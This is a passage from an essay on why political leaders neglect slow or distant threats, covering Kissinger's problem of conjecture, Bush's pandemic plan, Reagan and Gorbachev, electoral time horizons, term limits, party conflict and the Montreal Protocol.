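If the defences were perfect, the estimate would stay at 20% for ever, because ten quiet years would be equally likely with or without an enemy. Whether or not the defences are perfect, success is never evidence that the threat was real.

Kissinger faced the problem again in government in September 1970, when Syrian tanks had entered Jordan and Israel wanted to know whether Washington would support a ground attack on them. In *White House Years*, the extracts from his memoirs in Time, Kissinger recalls urging Nixon to put off the decision for two hours and consult his senior advisers. Nixon soon called back and told him to give Israel the go-ahead. The Syrians withdrew within days, before Israel attacked. Historians still disagree about whether they withdrew because they feared Israel and the United States or because they had lost too many tanks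 to Jordan.

Evidence that the threat was real sometimes emerges. Inspectors may find the weapon, a defector may describe the programme, or a neighbouring country may ignore the same warning and suffer for it. A leader can also say in advance what evidence would show that the danger had passed. This is especially important because anyone who wants to start a war or build a weapon can claim that proof will come too late, even when the threat is imaginary.

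### What became of the 2005 pandemic plan

Ferguson told PBS's *Amanpour and Company* that the problem of conjecture also discourages politicians from preparing for pandemics. George W. Bush seems to have overcome this with his flu plan, but the plan took less courage than it might appear. The Senate had already adopted a $7.9 billion package the week before he asked for $7.1 billion, according to PBS's *Pandemic Flu Plan Announced*. Bird flu had just spread from Asia to Europe. Congress would almost certainly have provided some of the money under another president.

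Bush's own contribution is easier to see before and after the speech. His interest began months earlier, and the work continued after the news coverage stopped. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December 2005 and added $2.3 billion in 2006. In May 2006 the White House published a plan with more than 300 tasks for government departments, most with deadlines. It is hard to separate Bush's persistence from his staff's, but a president shows persistence largely by asking officials what they have done since the last meeting.

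The results under later governments were uneven:

- **Vaccines.** A factory in North Carolina that could grow flu vaccine in cell cultures opened in 2009, and regulators approved its vaccine for ordinary seasonal flu in 2012.
- **Research.** In 2006 Congress created an agency, BARDA, to develop drugs and vaccines for emergencies. It helped to pay for the COVID-19 vaccines in 2020.
- **Masks.** The government handed out about 85 million N95 respirators from its stockpile during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them.
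- **Ventilators.** Health officials hired a small company in 2010 to design a cheap portable ventilator. A larger company bought it and got out of the contract in 2014, and the stockpile had no new ventilators from the project when COVID-19 arrived.

The vaccine factory had vaccine to sell every winter, and BARDA had a legal mandate and a staff. Replacing the masks depended on someone deciding to buy more, as does replacing stockpiled drugs when they expire.

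Weak will does not explain all the failures. Barack Obama warned in a 2014 speech that a deadly airborne disease would likely come one day, and his administration set up a White House office for pandemics. But Congress was limiting spending after the financial crisis, and Donald Trump's administration merged the office into another in 2018. Bush had only three years to push his plan, so the parts that lasted were mostly those that no longer needed a president to push them.

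### Reagan and Gorbachev

By the mid-1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads between them. President Ronald Reagan had increased military spending and called the Soviet Union an evil empire, but he also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, which most of his advisers considered unrealistic. Paul Lettow's *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005) traces this wish to the 1940s. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, also wanted deep cuts in nuclear arsenals.

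Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986. Declassified American notes of the last session record Reagan saying he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons and Gorbachev agreeing that they could do it. The talks then collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles. Gorbachev wanted research on it confined to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused. This took some determination, since he was giving up an agreement he had wanted for years, but it was hardly restraint. The shield did not exist, and the United States never built it in the form he imagined.

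Gorbachev made the next concession in February 1987, when he offered a separate deal on medium-range missiles without any limit on the shield. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the two leaders signed that December, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Gorbachev showed restraint in agreeing to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the other side.

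Both men met resistance at home. Nixon and Kissinger warned against the emerging deal in a joint newspaper article. Howard Phillips of the Conservative Caucus, a pressure group, called Reagan a "useful idiot" for Soviet propaganda. But most Americans supported the treaty, and the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Reagan could not run for president again, and he badly needed a success after the scandal over his administration's secret arms sales to Iran. He showed courage, but he lost little by it beyond the support of some old allies.

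Gorbachev risked more. Soviet commanders were especially angry that he had agreed to scrap a new missile, the SS-23, whose range they said was too short for the treaty to cover. In May 1987 a West German teenager landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace his defence minister. The new minister joined the 1991 coup attempt against him. The plotters mainly feared that the Soviet Union would break up, but Gorbachev's concessions to the West had also turned many of them against him.

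Historians disagree about how much choice Gorbachev had. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline left the Soviet Union with few alternatives to retreat. Archie Brown replied in *The Human Factor* (2020) that no other likely leader would have gone so far. The order of events somewhat favours Brown. The economy was already struggling under Yuri Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, who both died in office, but neither offered a similar retreat. Reagan was president throughout, so a change of president cannot explain the difference. But this is only one case, and oil prices collapsed and the Chernobyl nuclear accident happened in 1986, after Gorbachev had taken over. Another leader might also have changed course after those events.

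Reagan's personal contribution was to trust Gorbachev when many of his own supporters did not. His reputation as an anti-communist also helped, because it made him harder to accuse of weakness for senators who might have made that charge against another president. This advantage came from his position, and an equally courageous leader with a softer reputation would not have had it.

A leader who shows restraint with one weapon may not show it with another. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes how the secret Soviet biological weapons programme continued through most of Gorbachev's time in power, with scientists working on plague and smallpox. It is uncertain how much he knew and when, but Britain and the United States confronted him about it in 1990 and he did not shut it down completely.

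### Kennedy's senators

The best-known account of political courage is John F. Kennedy's *Profiles in Courage* (1956), which tells the stories of eight US senators who risked their careers to act on their own judgment. Kennedy was a senator himself, and his assistant Theodore Sorensen drafted much of the book. Kennedy's interest in the subject began with a student thesis on British leaders who failed to challenge public opposition to rearming in the 1930s, according to a US Senate page on the book. Those leaders faced a clear case of the problem of conjecture.

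Kennedy thought the hardest test of courage was defying the voters who controlled one's future, so he left out famous rebels such as Robert La Follette, who fought their party and their president but had support at home. He also thought that compromise could take as much courage as standing on principle. He believed his senators acted bravely because they needed to respect themselves more than they needed other people's approval, not because they loved the public more than themselves. Weber had warned that vanity makes politicians irresponsible, and the self-respect Kennedy described can be close to vanity. A leader who cares a great deal about being courageous may pick fights in order to feel courageous.

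Kennedy thought a political stand could be courageous even if it later proved wrong, just as nobody judges a soldier's bravery by asking which side he fought on. He was answering the objection that people call a stand courageous only if it later proves right, and otherwise call it obstinate. Three of the senators he profiled disagreed about the Compromise of 1850, a set of laws meant to keep the United States together despite the conflict over slavery. He admired all three, though they could not all have been right.

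This is a good answer, but Kennedy does not quite stick to it. At the end of the book he reassures readers that many of the senators went on to further success and that the rest were later vindicated. A leader who prevents a disaster cannot have that comfort, because nobody will ever know that it would have happened.

It can also be hard to tell whether an act was courageous. Kennedy admired Edmund Ross, whose vote in 1868 saved President Andrew Johnson from removal. Ross lost his seat, but soon after the vote he had asked Johnson for government jobs for his friends. He may have voted on principle and then wanted a reward, or expected the reward from the beginning.

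### Courage in a mistaken cause

If a leader can be courageous and wrong, courage can make a bad judgment more dangerous. On 18 March 2003 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, asked the House of Commons to support an invasion of Iraq, mainly because he believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. He ended his speech by asking MPs to show that they had "the courage to do the right thing". Around a million people had marched against the war in London, and 139 of his own party's MPs voted that the case for it was still unproven. Blair later said he had been ready to lose his job.

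Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons. A public inquiry under John Chilcot found in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. British intelligence had warned Blair before the war that an invasion would increase the danger from al-Qaeda, and that weapons material might reach terrorists if the regime collapsed. After the invasion, looters took radioactive material from Iraq's main nuclear site before American troops secured it.

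The United States would probably have invaded without Britain, so Blair may have had little effect on the outcome. But a more timid prime minister with the same mistaken belief might have given in to the marchers and kept Britain out.

### What researchers can measure

The closest research is on resolve. In a talk that NSI summarised in *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), the political scientist Joshua Kertzer described it as the ability to stand firm while others back down. Nobody can observe it directly. He argued that it depends on both the situation, such as the costs of fighting and of giving in, and personal dispositions: patience, self-control, willingness to take risks and concern for honour. Scholars use resolve to explain events from battles to elections, but Kertzer complained in the summary of a talk at UC Santa Barbara that they have little idea why some people have more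 of it than others.

Kertzer (2017), in *Resolve, Time, and Risk*, tested part of this account on members of the public by measuring how soon they wanted to abandon an imagined military intervention. Casualties made people about 25% more likely to want to leave at any given stage, and the prospect of damage to the country's reputation made them about 21% less likely. People who gave full weight to the future were 64% less likely to want to leave than people who gave it none, although the margin of error ran from 13% to 85%. This supports the idea that patience helps people persist, but other causes could also matter a great deal.

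Kertzer also studied how great powers behaved in military interventions between 1946 and 2003, which is closer to how real leaders behave. But resolve in war is a poor guide to the qualities needed to manage technological threats, because restraint often means backing down when one could have gone on. Gorbachev would score lower on a measure of resolve for withdrawing his army from Afghanistan in 1989, although he had to stand up to people who thought the withdrawal humiliating.

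No validated measure of political courage exists. Psychologists have questionnaires that ask people how they act when they are afraid, but nobody has shown that the answers predict what a head of government will do when their career is at stake. Counting a politician's votes against the party does not work either, because a rebel in a safe seat may risk nothing and a loyal member may be defying furious voters. To test for courage properly, researchers would need to know what leaders privately believed about a threat and what they expected to lose by acting on it. Historians can sometimes find this out when archives open, usually decades later, but leaders who saw a danger and decided to keep quiet had good reason not to write it down.

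## How elections shorten a leader's time horizon

A leader with the judgment, decency and courage to act on a distant threat still has to face voters, usually within four or five years. The electoral horizon is the time until the next election, over which a leader can expect credit or blame from voters. Many political scientists think that it explains the neglect of slow dangers better than any personal failing does. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

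1. Voters judge governments by recent results and give little weight to the distant future.
2. Leaders believe this about voters.
3. Leaders want to win re-election and choose policies accordingly.
4. Leaders therefore neglect threats that will probably arrive after the next election.

Elections can shorten a leader's time horizon even if voters are not short-sighted. Leaders who wrongly believe that voters are short-sighted will still neglect distant threats, and even patient voters may give a leader little reason to act.

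### Why patience is not enough

Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance of a laboratory accident that would start a serious epidemic, and that a government can pay for defences that would contain it. The country has about an 8% chance of needing the defences at least once in a four-year term, and about a 64% chance over fifty years. A voter who cares as much about the next fifty years as about next week should want the defences, because the country will probably need them. But of every 100 leaders who build them, about 92 will face the next election having spent the money without an accident occurring. The other eight will have contained an outbreak that the public may hardly notice, which is another example of Kissinger's problem of conjecture.

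Patient voters therefore have to reward the decision before they see its results, when they know only the cost and the forecast. To do that, they must have heard about the decision, believe the forecast, and expect later governments to maintain the defences. If any of these conditions is missing, a patient voter may vote exactly as an impatient one would.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

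Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether voters rewarded the president's party for disaster spending in the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared the party's vote in each county with federal spending there on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and on preparedness, such as flood control. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points, but preparedness spending brought no detectable gain.

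They also estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending, or about $6.7 million over two election cycles, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49 million, or roughly $7 for every dollar. Flood defences last longer than one cycle, so their estimate of the full benefit, after allowing for interest and wear, was about $15 for every dollar. On their figures, a president had to spend about $27,000 on relief to win one extra vote. The same sum spent on preparedness would have prevented roughly $400,000 of damage but won no votes. The $15 is an average, and further projects would probably do less good because governments tend to start with the most urgent. Still, between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

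Despite the paper's title, these voters do not look impatient in the usual sense. Relief spending over three years was linked to votes about as strongly as spending in the final year alone. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term, so the problem was not simply that the wrong president got the credit. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Money for clearing debris, which helps a whole town, won none. People may have noticed a cheque with their name on it. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether preparedness spending would win votes if it also went to individuals, because only 0.4% of it did.

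County results cannot show whether voters disliked preparedness or had never heard of it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, asked Americans directly. In large national surveys, most people wanted more spending on prevention even when it meant giving up something else, and they rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Many mentioned prevention unprompted. Actual ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others, which suggests that people also support prevention when they vote.

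These findings are compatible with the county results, because voters, unlike survey respondents, have to find out for themselves what a candidate has done to prevent disasters, and relief gets more news coverage than prevention. Trexler and Mullin (2024), in *Local News Reporting and Mass Attitudes on Infrastructure Investment*, tested how much news coverage matters. They showed 3,310 Americans a mock newspaper article about a city with an ageing dam or sewer system. The mayor opposed a plan to borrow money for improvements, which would cost the average homeowner $40 a year, and a challenger supported it. Some people read little more than that. Others also read that inspectors had repeatedly warned the city's leaders, or that part of the system had failed. The fuller articles increased support for the spending and made people more likely to vote against the mayor.

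Public attention can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents put repairing the levees and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The questions were different, so the real drop was probably smaller, but a leader who wants money for levees should ask for it soon after a flood.

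### Impatience or distrust

Voters and leaders who reject a long-term policy may be impatient, or they may doubt that the promised benefit will ever arrive. A voter who trusts the government completely but discounts the future at 3% a year gives a benefit due in 40 years about 36% of the weight of the same benefit due in five. A perfectly patient voter who sees a 3% chance each year that some government will cancel the policy gives the later benefit about 34%. Bechtel, Jensen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring time preferences in large surveys* that standard methods tend to mix up impatience and doubt.

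Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why do citizens discount the future?*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of impatience and uncertainty, and concluded that uncertainty mattered much more. Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, describe the experiment for general readers. Americans considered a plan to raise taxes and trim public pensions slightly now to avoid much bigger tax rises and cuts later. Some read that the pension system would otherwise run short of money in five years, and others read that it would in 40. Support was nearly 20% higher in the five-year group. But the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government, and it mattered less when the researchers assured people that the reform was a simple matter of bookkeeping.

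If Jacobs and Matthews are right, leaders can win support for long-term spending by making their promises harder to break. In follow-up studies, Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes when the money would go into a trust fund with a fixed legal purpose, and more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government was in charge instead of Congress. A pandemic stockpile with its own protected fund might therefore be more popular than one that depends on each year's budget.

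Newer experiments support the claim that voters are fairly patient. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, asked 2,405 people in the United Kingdom to choose between policies that would save different numbers of lives at different times. Respondents preferred policies that paid off sooner. Those aged 55 and over were 32 percentage points less likely to choose a policy that paid off in 100 years than one that paid off within ten. But support did not drop sharply at the point where respondents could expect to be dead, as it would have if they cared only about benefits they would live to see.

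People also much preferred saving 100,000 lives in the far future to saving 500 within their own lifetimes. This rules out only severe impatience, because 100,000 is 200 times 500. Someone who discounts lives at 5% a year would still value 100,000 lives a century from now as much as about 760 today.

Barnfield built on earlier experiments, including one in Finland with about 830 people. In the Finnish experiment, policies whose benefits would take five to ten years to arrive were as popular as those that would take two years or less. A wait of 20 to 30 years reduced a policy's support by about 4 percentage points, while a large tax increase reduced it by 19. The voters were willing to wait well past the next election, which is good news for a leader with a four-year term. But people who trusted politicians were not clearly more patient than people who did not, which counts against Jacobs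 and Matthews' explanation. This test was weak, though, because only 87 of the participants had high trust.

A person's time horizon may also change. *Valuing the Future* (2024) used a survey that followed 9,500 Americans from 2010 to 2014, 187 of whom became parents in that time. Support for immediate action on climate change rose by about 4 percentage points more among the new parents than among similar people without children. But Barnfield found that British parents discounted future benefits much as other people did.

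### What politicians believe about voters

Politicians think voters are more short-sighted than citizens do. For *Politicians' Theories of Voting Behavior*, Lucas, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) put eight questions to 982 national and regional politicians in 11 countries and to 12,082 citizens. On whether people think about the short term (0) or the long term (10) when they vote, politicians' answers were more than a point lower on average. Politicians were also more likely to say that voters blame them for events outside their control. Across all eight questions, 73% of politicians had a generally bleak view of how people vote, compared with about a third of citizens. However, politicians were no more likely than citizens to call voters ignorant.

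The survey cannot show who is right. Politicians spend much more time with voters, but citizens know how they make their own choices, and either group may be mistaken. On disasters, at least, the politicians seem to be wrong. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* (Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, 2022) reports surveys of state legislators and the American public, which found the public equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to 2035 Initiative's summary of the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*.

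Such a mistake can reinforce itself. A governor who thinks that nobody cares about flood defences will not hold a press conference about them, so voters never hear of them and the governor wins no votes, which then looks like proof that nobody cares. Lucas and colleagues similarly worry that politicians who expect voters to be short-sighted may hand out money just before elections, and that voters may learn from this that elections are about immediate payouts.

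### The bridge study

Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, tested whether politicians with different beliefs about voters make different decisions. In annual surveys from 2020 to 2022, they asked local politicians in Canada to imagine that a busy bridge was in very poor repair. One plan was to make emergency repairs within months, which would keep the bridge open for another ten years. The other was to build a new bridge, which would take five years, disrupt traffic throughout and last at least 60 years. The repairs would be finished before the next election, and the new bridge would open after it.

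The question drew 2,456 responses from more than 1,500 politicians, and a majority chose the new bridge every year. After 2020, the researchers rewrote the question to emphasise a long detour, serious congestion and frustrated residents, and support for the new bridge fell by about 12 percentage points. Comparing the same politicians' answers to both versions showed a fall of 11 points, so a change in who took part cannot explain the drop. But the new wording also shortened the emergency repairs from four months to ten weeks, and some politicians may have switched because this made patching the bridge more attractive.

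In 2022 the researchers also asked whether voters focus on the short term or the long term. Of the politicians who answered, 48% leaned towards the short term, 35% towards the long term, and 17% chose the exact middle. Those who thought voters look far ahead were about 16 points more likely to choose the new bridge. The description of worse traffic reduced support by 13 points among politicians who considered voters short-sighted and by 8 points among those who considered them far-sighted. Sheffer and colleagues suggest that trusting voters to look ahead makes politicians less sensitive to early drawbacks, but the 5-point gap could be due to chance.

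The 16-point difference is harder to dismiss, but the belief may not have caused it. Patient politicians may assume that other people are patient too. A councillor who has already backed an unpopular project also has a reason to hope that voters will come to support it.

Politicians showed no detectable move towards the quick repair as an election approached. This held both when the researchers followed the same politicians over time and when they compared politicians close to an election with others who had years to go. They could make the second comparison because Canadian provinces hold municipal elections on different dates.

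Sheffer and colleagues give several reasons for caution about this result. Canadian local politicians usually win re-election, so many have little to fear. Elections may affect decisions only in the last few months or weeks before a vote, which a measure in years could miss. Politicians may also think voters do not mind roadworks, or do not base their votes on them. The study covered one country and one kind of policy, and relied on a single question about voters' horizons. Replacing a bridge is also a much easier case than preparing for an engineered virus, because drivers can see the old bridge crumbling and will certainly use the new one.

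### What governments do before elections

Records of what governments did give the standard argument more support, though less than its reputation suggests. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus worked out how a government would behave if voters remembered recent events better than older ones. Lower unemployment wins votes at once, while the inflation it brings builds up later. The government would therefore create a boom just before each election, then let unemployment rise soon afterwards to bring inflation down, when voters have the longest time to forget. Nordhaus compared this prediction with unemployment in nine countries between 1947 and 1972. The pattern was clear in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, faint in France and Sweden, and absent in Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan.

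Later researchers looked at budgets, which governments control more directly. In *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005), Adi Brender and Allan Drazen studied 68 democracies and found that deficits grew in election years, but only in the new democracies. In 2008, they found that larger election-year deficits made re-election less likely in established democracies. Voters with long experience of elections may recognise when a government is running a deficit to win their support.

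But governments sometimes impose costs early. In 1997 Canada's federal government agreed with most of the provinces to raise contributions to the public pension plan from about 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003, so that the plan could pay people who would retire decades later. The governing party won the election that June and another in 2000. Many other things affected those elections, but the example shows that a government can survive imposing a large early cost. Alan Jacobs argued in *Governing for the Long Term* (2011) that theories of extreme short-sightedness cannot explain decisions like this one.

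Another limitation of the budget-cycle studies and the bridge study is that they test only whether the date of an election matters. A leader who worries about voters throughout the term will behave the same way in the first year as in the last, so these studies would miss the influence of elections on that leader. A better test compares leaders who can run again with those who cannot.

### Leaders who cannot run again

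US states provide that comparison because many of them limit how long a governor may serve. In *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?* (1995), Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending rose when a Democratic governor could not run again. This shows that the prospect of an election affects policy, but not that governors use their freedom to plan ahead, since the extra spending may not be for long-term projects.

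Governors in their last permitted term also tend to have more experience, which could affect their results. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011), in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, accounted for this by comparing states with different term limits. A first-term governor can run again under a two-term limit but not under a one-term limit. When governors had equal experience, states whose governors could run again had faster economic growth and lower taxes, spending and borrowing costs. Similarly, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, found that Brazilian mayors who could run again misused 27% less public money than mayors who could not.

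The prospect of re-election gives leaders a reason to work hard and stay honest, and a term limit removes that reason along with any pressure to think short-term. In *How Elections Matter*, John List and Daniel Sturm (2006) found that governors who could run again spent more on the environment than those who could not in states with many environmentalist voters, and less in states with few. Elections can thus lengthen a leader's horizon if enough people vote on a long-term issue. Few people yet vote on laboratory safety, so governors might find it easier to tighten or abolish inspections in a final term, depending on their own views.

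A leader's character probably matters more once re-election is no longer possible. Many leaders in that position still want their party to win, but they have less reason to hide what they care about. While re-election is still possible, behavior driven by incentives can be mistaken for a sign of character, as may have happened with Brazil's women mayors during the pandemic.

One leader's final term is weak evidence of how term limits affect long-term planning, as George W. Bush's record shows. Federal preparedness spending for natural disasters fell from $1.59 a person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, when Bush was running again, according to Healy and Malhotra. Bush made his pandemic flu funding request a year after the 2004 election, when he could not run again. But money had moved towards counterterrorism after 2001, and by late 2005 bird flu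 and Hurricane Katrina had put preparedness in the news, so the change may have had little to do with term limits.

### Longer terms

Longer terms would keep leaders accountable while giving them more time. The evidence that longer terms help legislators is unusually good, because some legislatures have assigned terms by lottery. When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, members of its lower house drew lots for terms of two or four years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi (2011), in *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians*, found that the members with four-year terms did more legislative work. They think members work harder on projects when they expect to be around for the results. Rocío Titiunik (2016), in *Drawing Your Senator from a Jar*, studied similar lotteries in Arkansas, Illinois and Texas. State senators with two-year terms introduced fewer bills and missed more votes than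 those with four-year terms, and did not seem more responsive to their constituents.

A longer term could help a president finish a vaccine factory. Bush's opened in 2009, just after he left office. But a longer term would add much less to the credit a leader can expect for preventing a rare disaster. If such a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, extending a term from four years to six raises the chance that the country needs its defences within the term from 8% to 11%. The leader would have to stay in office for 35 years for that chance to exceed one half.

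### Rulers who face no election

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) that a secure autocrat has good reason to invest in the country, because the autocrat will collect taxes from it for decades. An autocrat who expects a coup has the opposite incentive and may grab whatever is available. Such a ruler's time horizon can be shorter than that of an elected president, who knows when the term will end.

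Even a secure ruler may use a long time horizon badly. The Soviet leaders who expanded their biological weapons programme in the 1970s faced no competitive elections and were planning years ahead. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the public had no free press to expose the lie and no way to vote the government out.

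## How party conflict limits what a leader can do

Party conflict can stop a policy even when its benefits would arrive next month, so it is a separate problem from voters' supposed short-sightedness. A prime minister who expected to govern for thirty years would have good reason to build defences against a danger twenty years away, but she would still need votes in parliament, and her opponents would still gain from her failures. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so even a patient president has to win over some opponents.

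Party conflict limits leaders in three main ways. Supporters judge a threat by what their own party's leaders say about it, the next government may undo what this one does, and parties punish members who cooperate with the other side.

### Taking cues from the party

Few voters can judge for themselves how dangerous a virus or an AI system is, so many rely on politicians they already trust. In *Party over Policy*, Geoffrey Cohen (2003) showed American students either a generous or a harsh welfare programme. When no party was named, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the harsh one. Students who were told which party supported the programme followed their own party almost regardless of the content, and most denied that the party had influenced them.

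Students may not care much about an invented programme, but researchers found a similar effect in Denmark with real ones. Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard were interviewing the same Danes repeatedly when parties suddenly reversed their positions on two important welfare benefits. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (2021), they report that the parties' supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier answers.

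Leaders can also change what people do in an emergency. After Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed COVID-19 in March 2020, people in the Brazilian towns that had supported him most began staying home less than people elsewhere, as Nicolás Ajzenman, Tiago Cavalcanti and Daniel Da Mata found in *More Than Words* (2023).

The opposing party's supporters are harder to persuade and may react against a leader's message. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula (2021), in *Party Cues in the News*, found that Republican voters became more sceptical about climate change after news coverage that featured Democratic politicians' warnings. Many other things were changing at the time, but their experiments gave similar results. A president who campaigns loudly about a threat may therefore alarm their own party's supporters but make the other party's supporters suspicious.

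### When the other party takes over

Suppose that the governing party changes at half of all elections, and that a new government repeals a particular safeguard half the time. The chance that the safeguard survives *n* elections is

(1 − 0.5 × 0.5)^*n*

If the opposition wins half of all elections and repeals the leader's preferred policy half the time it wins, the policy has a 13% chance of surviving seven elections, or about 28 years. If the opposition had helped to write the policy and would repeal it only one time in ten, the chance would be 70%. A compromise only a fifth as effective would then offer about as much expected protection in year 28 as the policy the leader preferred.

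American laws follow this pattern to some extent. In *After Enactment*, Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) tracked federal programmes from 1971 to 2003. Congress was more likely to end or cut a programme if the party balance in Congress had shifted since the programme was created.

AI policy has already been reversed once. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Neither the order nor its revocation required a vote in Congress.

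### The price of cooperating

In late 2009 Malcolm Turnbull, leader of Australia's opposition Liberal Party, agreed to support the Labor government's plan to make companies pay for carbon emissions. He had the courage to risk his job over the plan, but Liberal members of parliament replaced him with Tony Abbott by 42 votes to 41, and the plan failed in the Senate the next day. The Greens, who thought it too weak, also voted against it. Labor later introduced a carbon price, but Abbott's government repealed it in 2014.

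US politicians face a similar danger in primaries, the elections in which party supporters choose their candidates. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin. He had also angered voters by supporting the bank bailout, so it is unclear how much the tax proposal contributed to his defeat.

There is better evidence that legislators' fear of primary voters affects how they vote. For *Rejecting Compromise* (2020), Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong asked state legislators how they would vote on proposals that gave them part of what they wanted. Those who expected primary voters to punish a compromise were especially likely to say they would vote no. Voters in general rewarded compromise, but some primary voters punished it, and a legislator in a safe seat has most to fear from that minority.

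### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 seems to show that leaders can overcome party conflict. Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher both disliked regulation, yet both supported worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals were common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, and they damage the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light. Two chemists had warned of the danger in 1974, and in May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

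Reagan's cabinet was deeply divided over CFCs, according to the declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024). The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted a freeze and a 20% cut, followed by a further 30% cut. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several other departments opposed the second cut, and some officials questioned again whether the science justified any cut. Paul Gigot, a White House Fellow, warned that the administration might find itself "in the unusual position of being allied with Germany's Green Party!"

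In May 1987 the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that the freeze and first cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. The second cut would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile. On 18 June Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." By 24 June he had initialled every option that the State Department and the environment agency both supported. The White House chose not to publicise that he had overruled his cabinet.

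Nobody has found a record of what changed Reagan's mind that week. The chief US negotiator, Richard Benedick, credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had pressed for a quick decision. The economists' figures probably helped, and so did the weakness of Reagan's conservative advisers during the Iran-Contra hearings. Officials also expected that, without a treaty, the courts would force cuts on American companies but not on their foreign competitors. Shultz later suggested that the president's surgery and his love of riding outdoors had made the issue real to him. Lee Thomas, who ran the environment agency, told TIME that Reagan was supportive, especially once it became clear that business was in favour and alternatives had a market.

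Business support came mainly from DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that CFCs had become barely profitable, while substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price. Customers would not pay that as long as they could buy CFCs, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for substitutes. The company had stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. In September 1986, nine months before Reagan's decision, it announced its support for international limits.

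The substitutes were only partly ready. DuPont had identified the leading one, HFC-134a, in 1976, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. But in its *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company estimated that selling alternatives in volume would take about five years, given the right incentives. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found that the treaty itself increased research on substitutes. An earlier version of the paper put the increase at 400% for patents and 500% for scientific articles, compared with similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. Reagan was asking industry for something difficult, but DuPont, its largest firm, expected to profit from it.

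Britain came to support ozone protection later, after its government had been one of the more reluctant in Europe during the negotiations. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how the British producer ICI, like DuPont, first opposed a binding agreement and later supported one. Thatcher, who had trained as a chemist, explained her own change in March 1989, when she hosted a conference on the ozone layer in London. In *TV Interview for Channel 4 (London Ozone Conference)*, she recalled going through the scientific papers herself before a speech to the Royal Society and being "really rather horrified at the urgency". She still refused to ban CFCs at once, saying that compulsion would have to wait until substitutes were available and that she would legislate only if industry did not cooperate.

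The disputed second cut accounted for only about 7% of the lives that the two cuts would save, according to figures from Reagan's economists. That may understate what Reagan's decision added, because a 50% cut made it clearer to companies that CFCs had no future, and governments later tightened the treaty into a complete phase-out. But a more timid president would probably still have signed a useful agreement.

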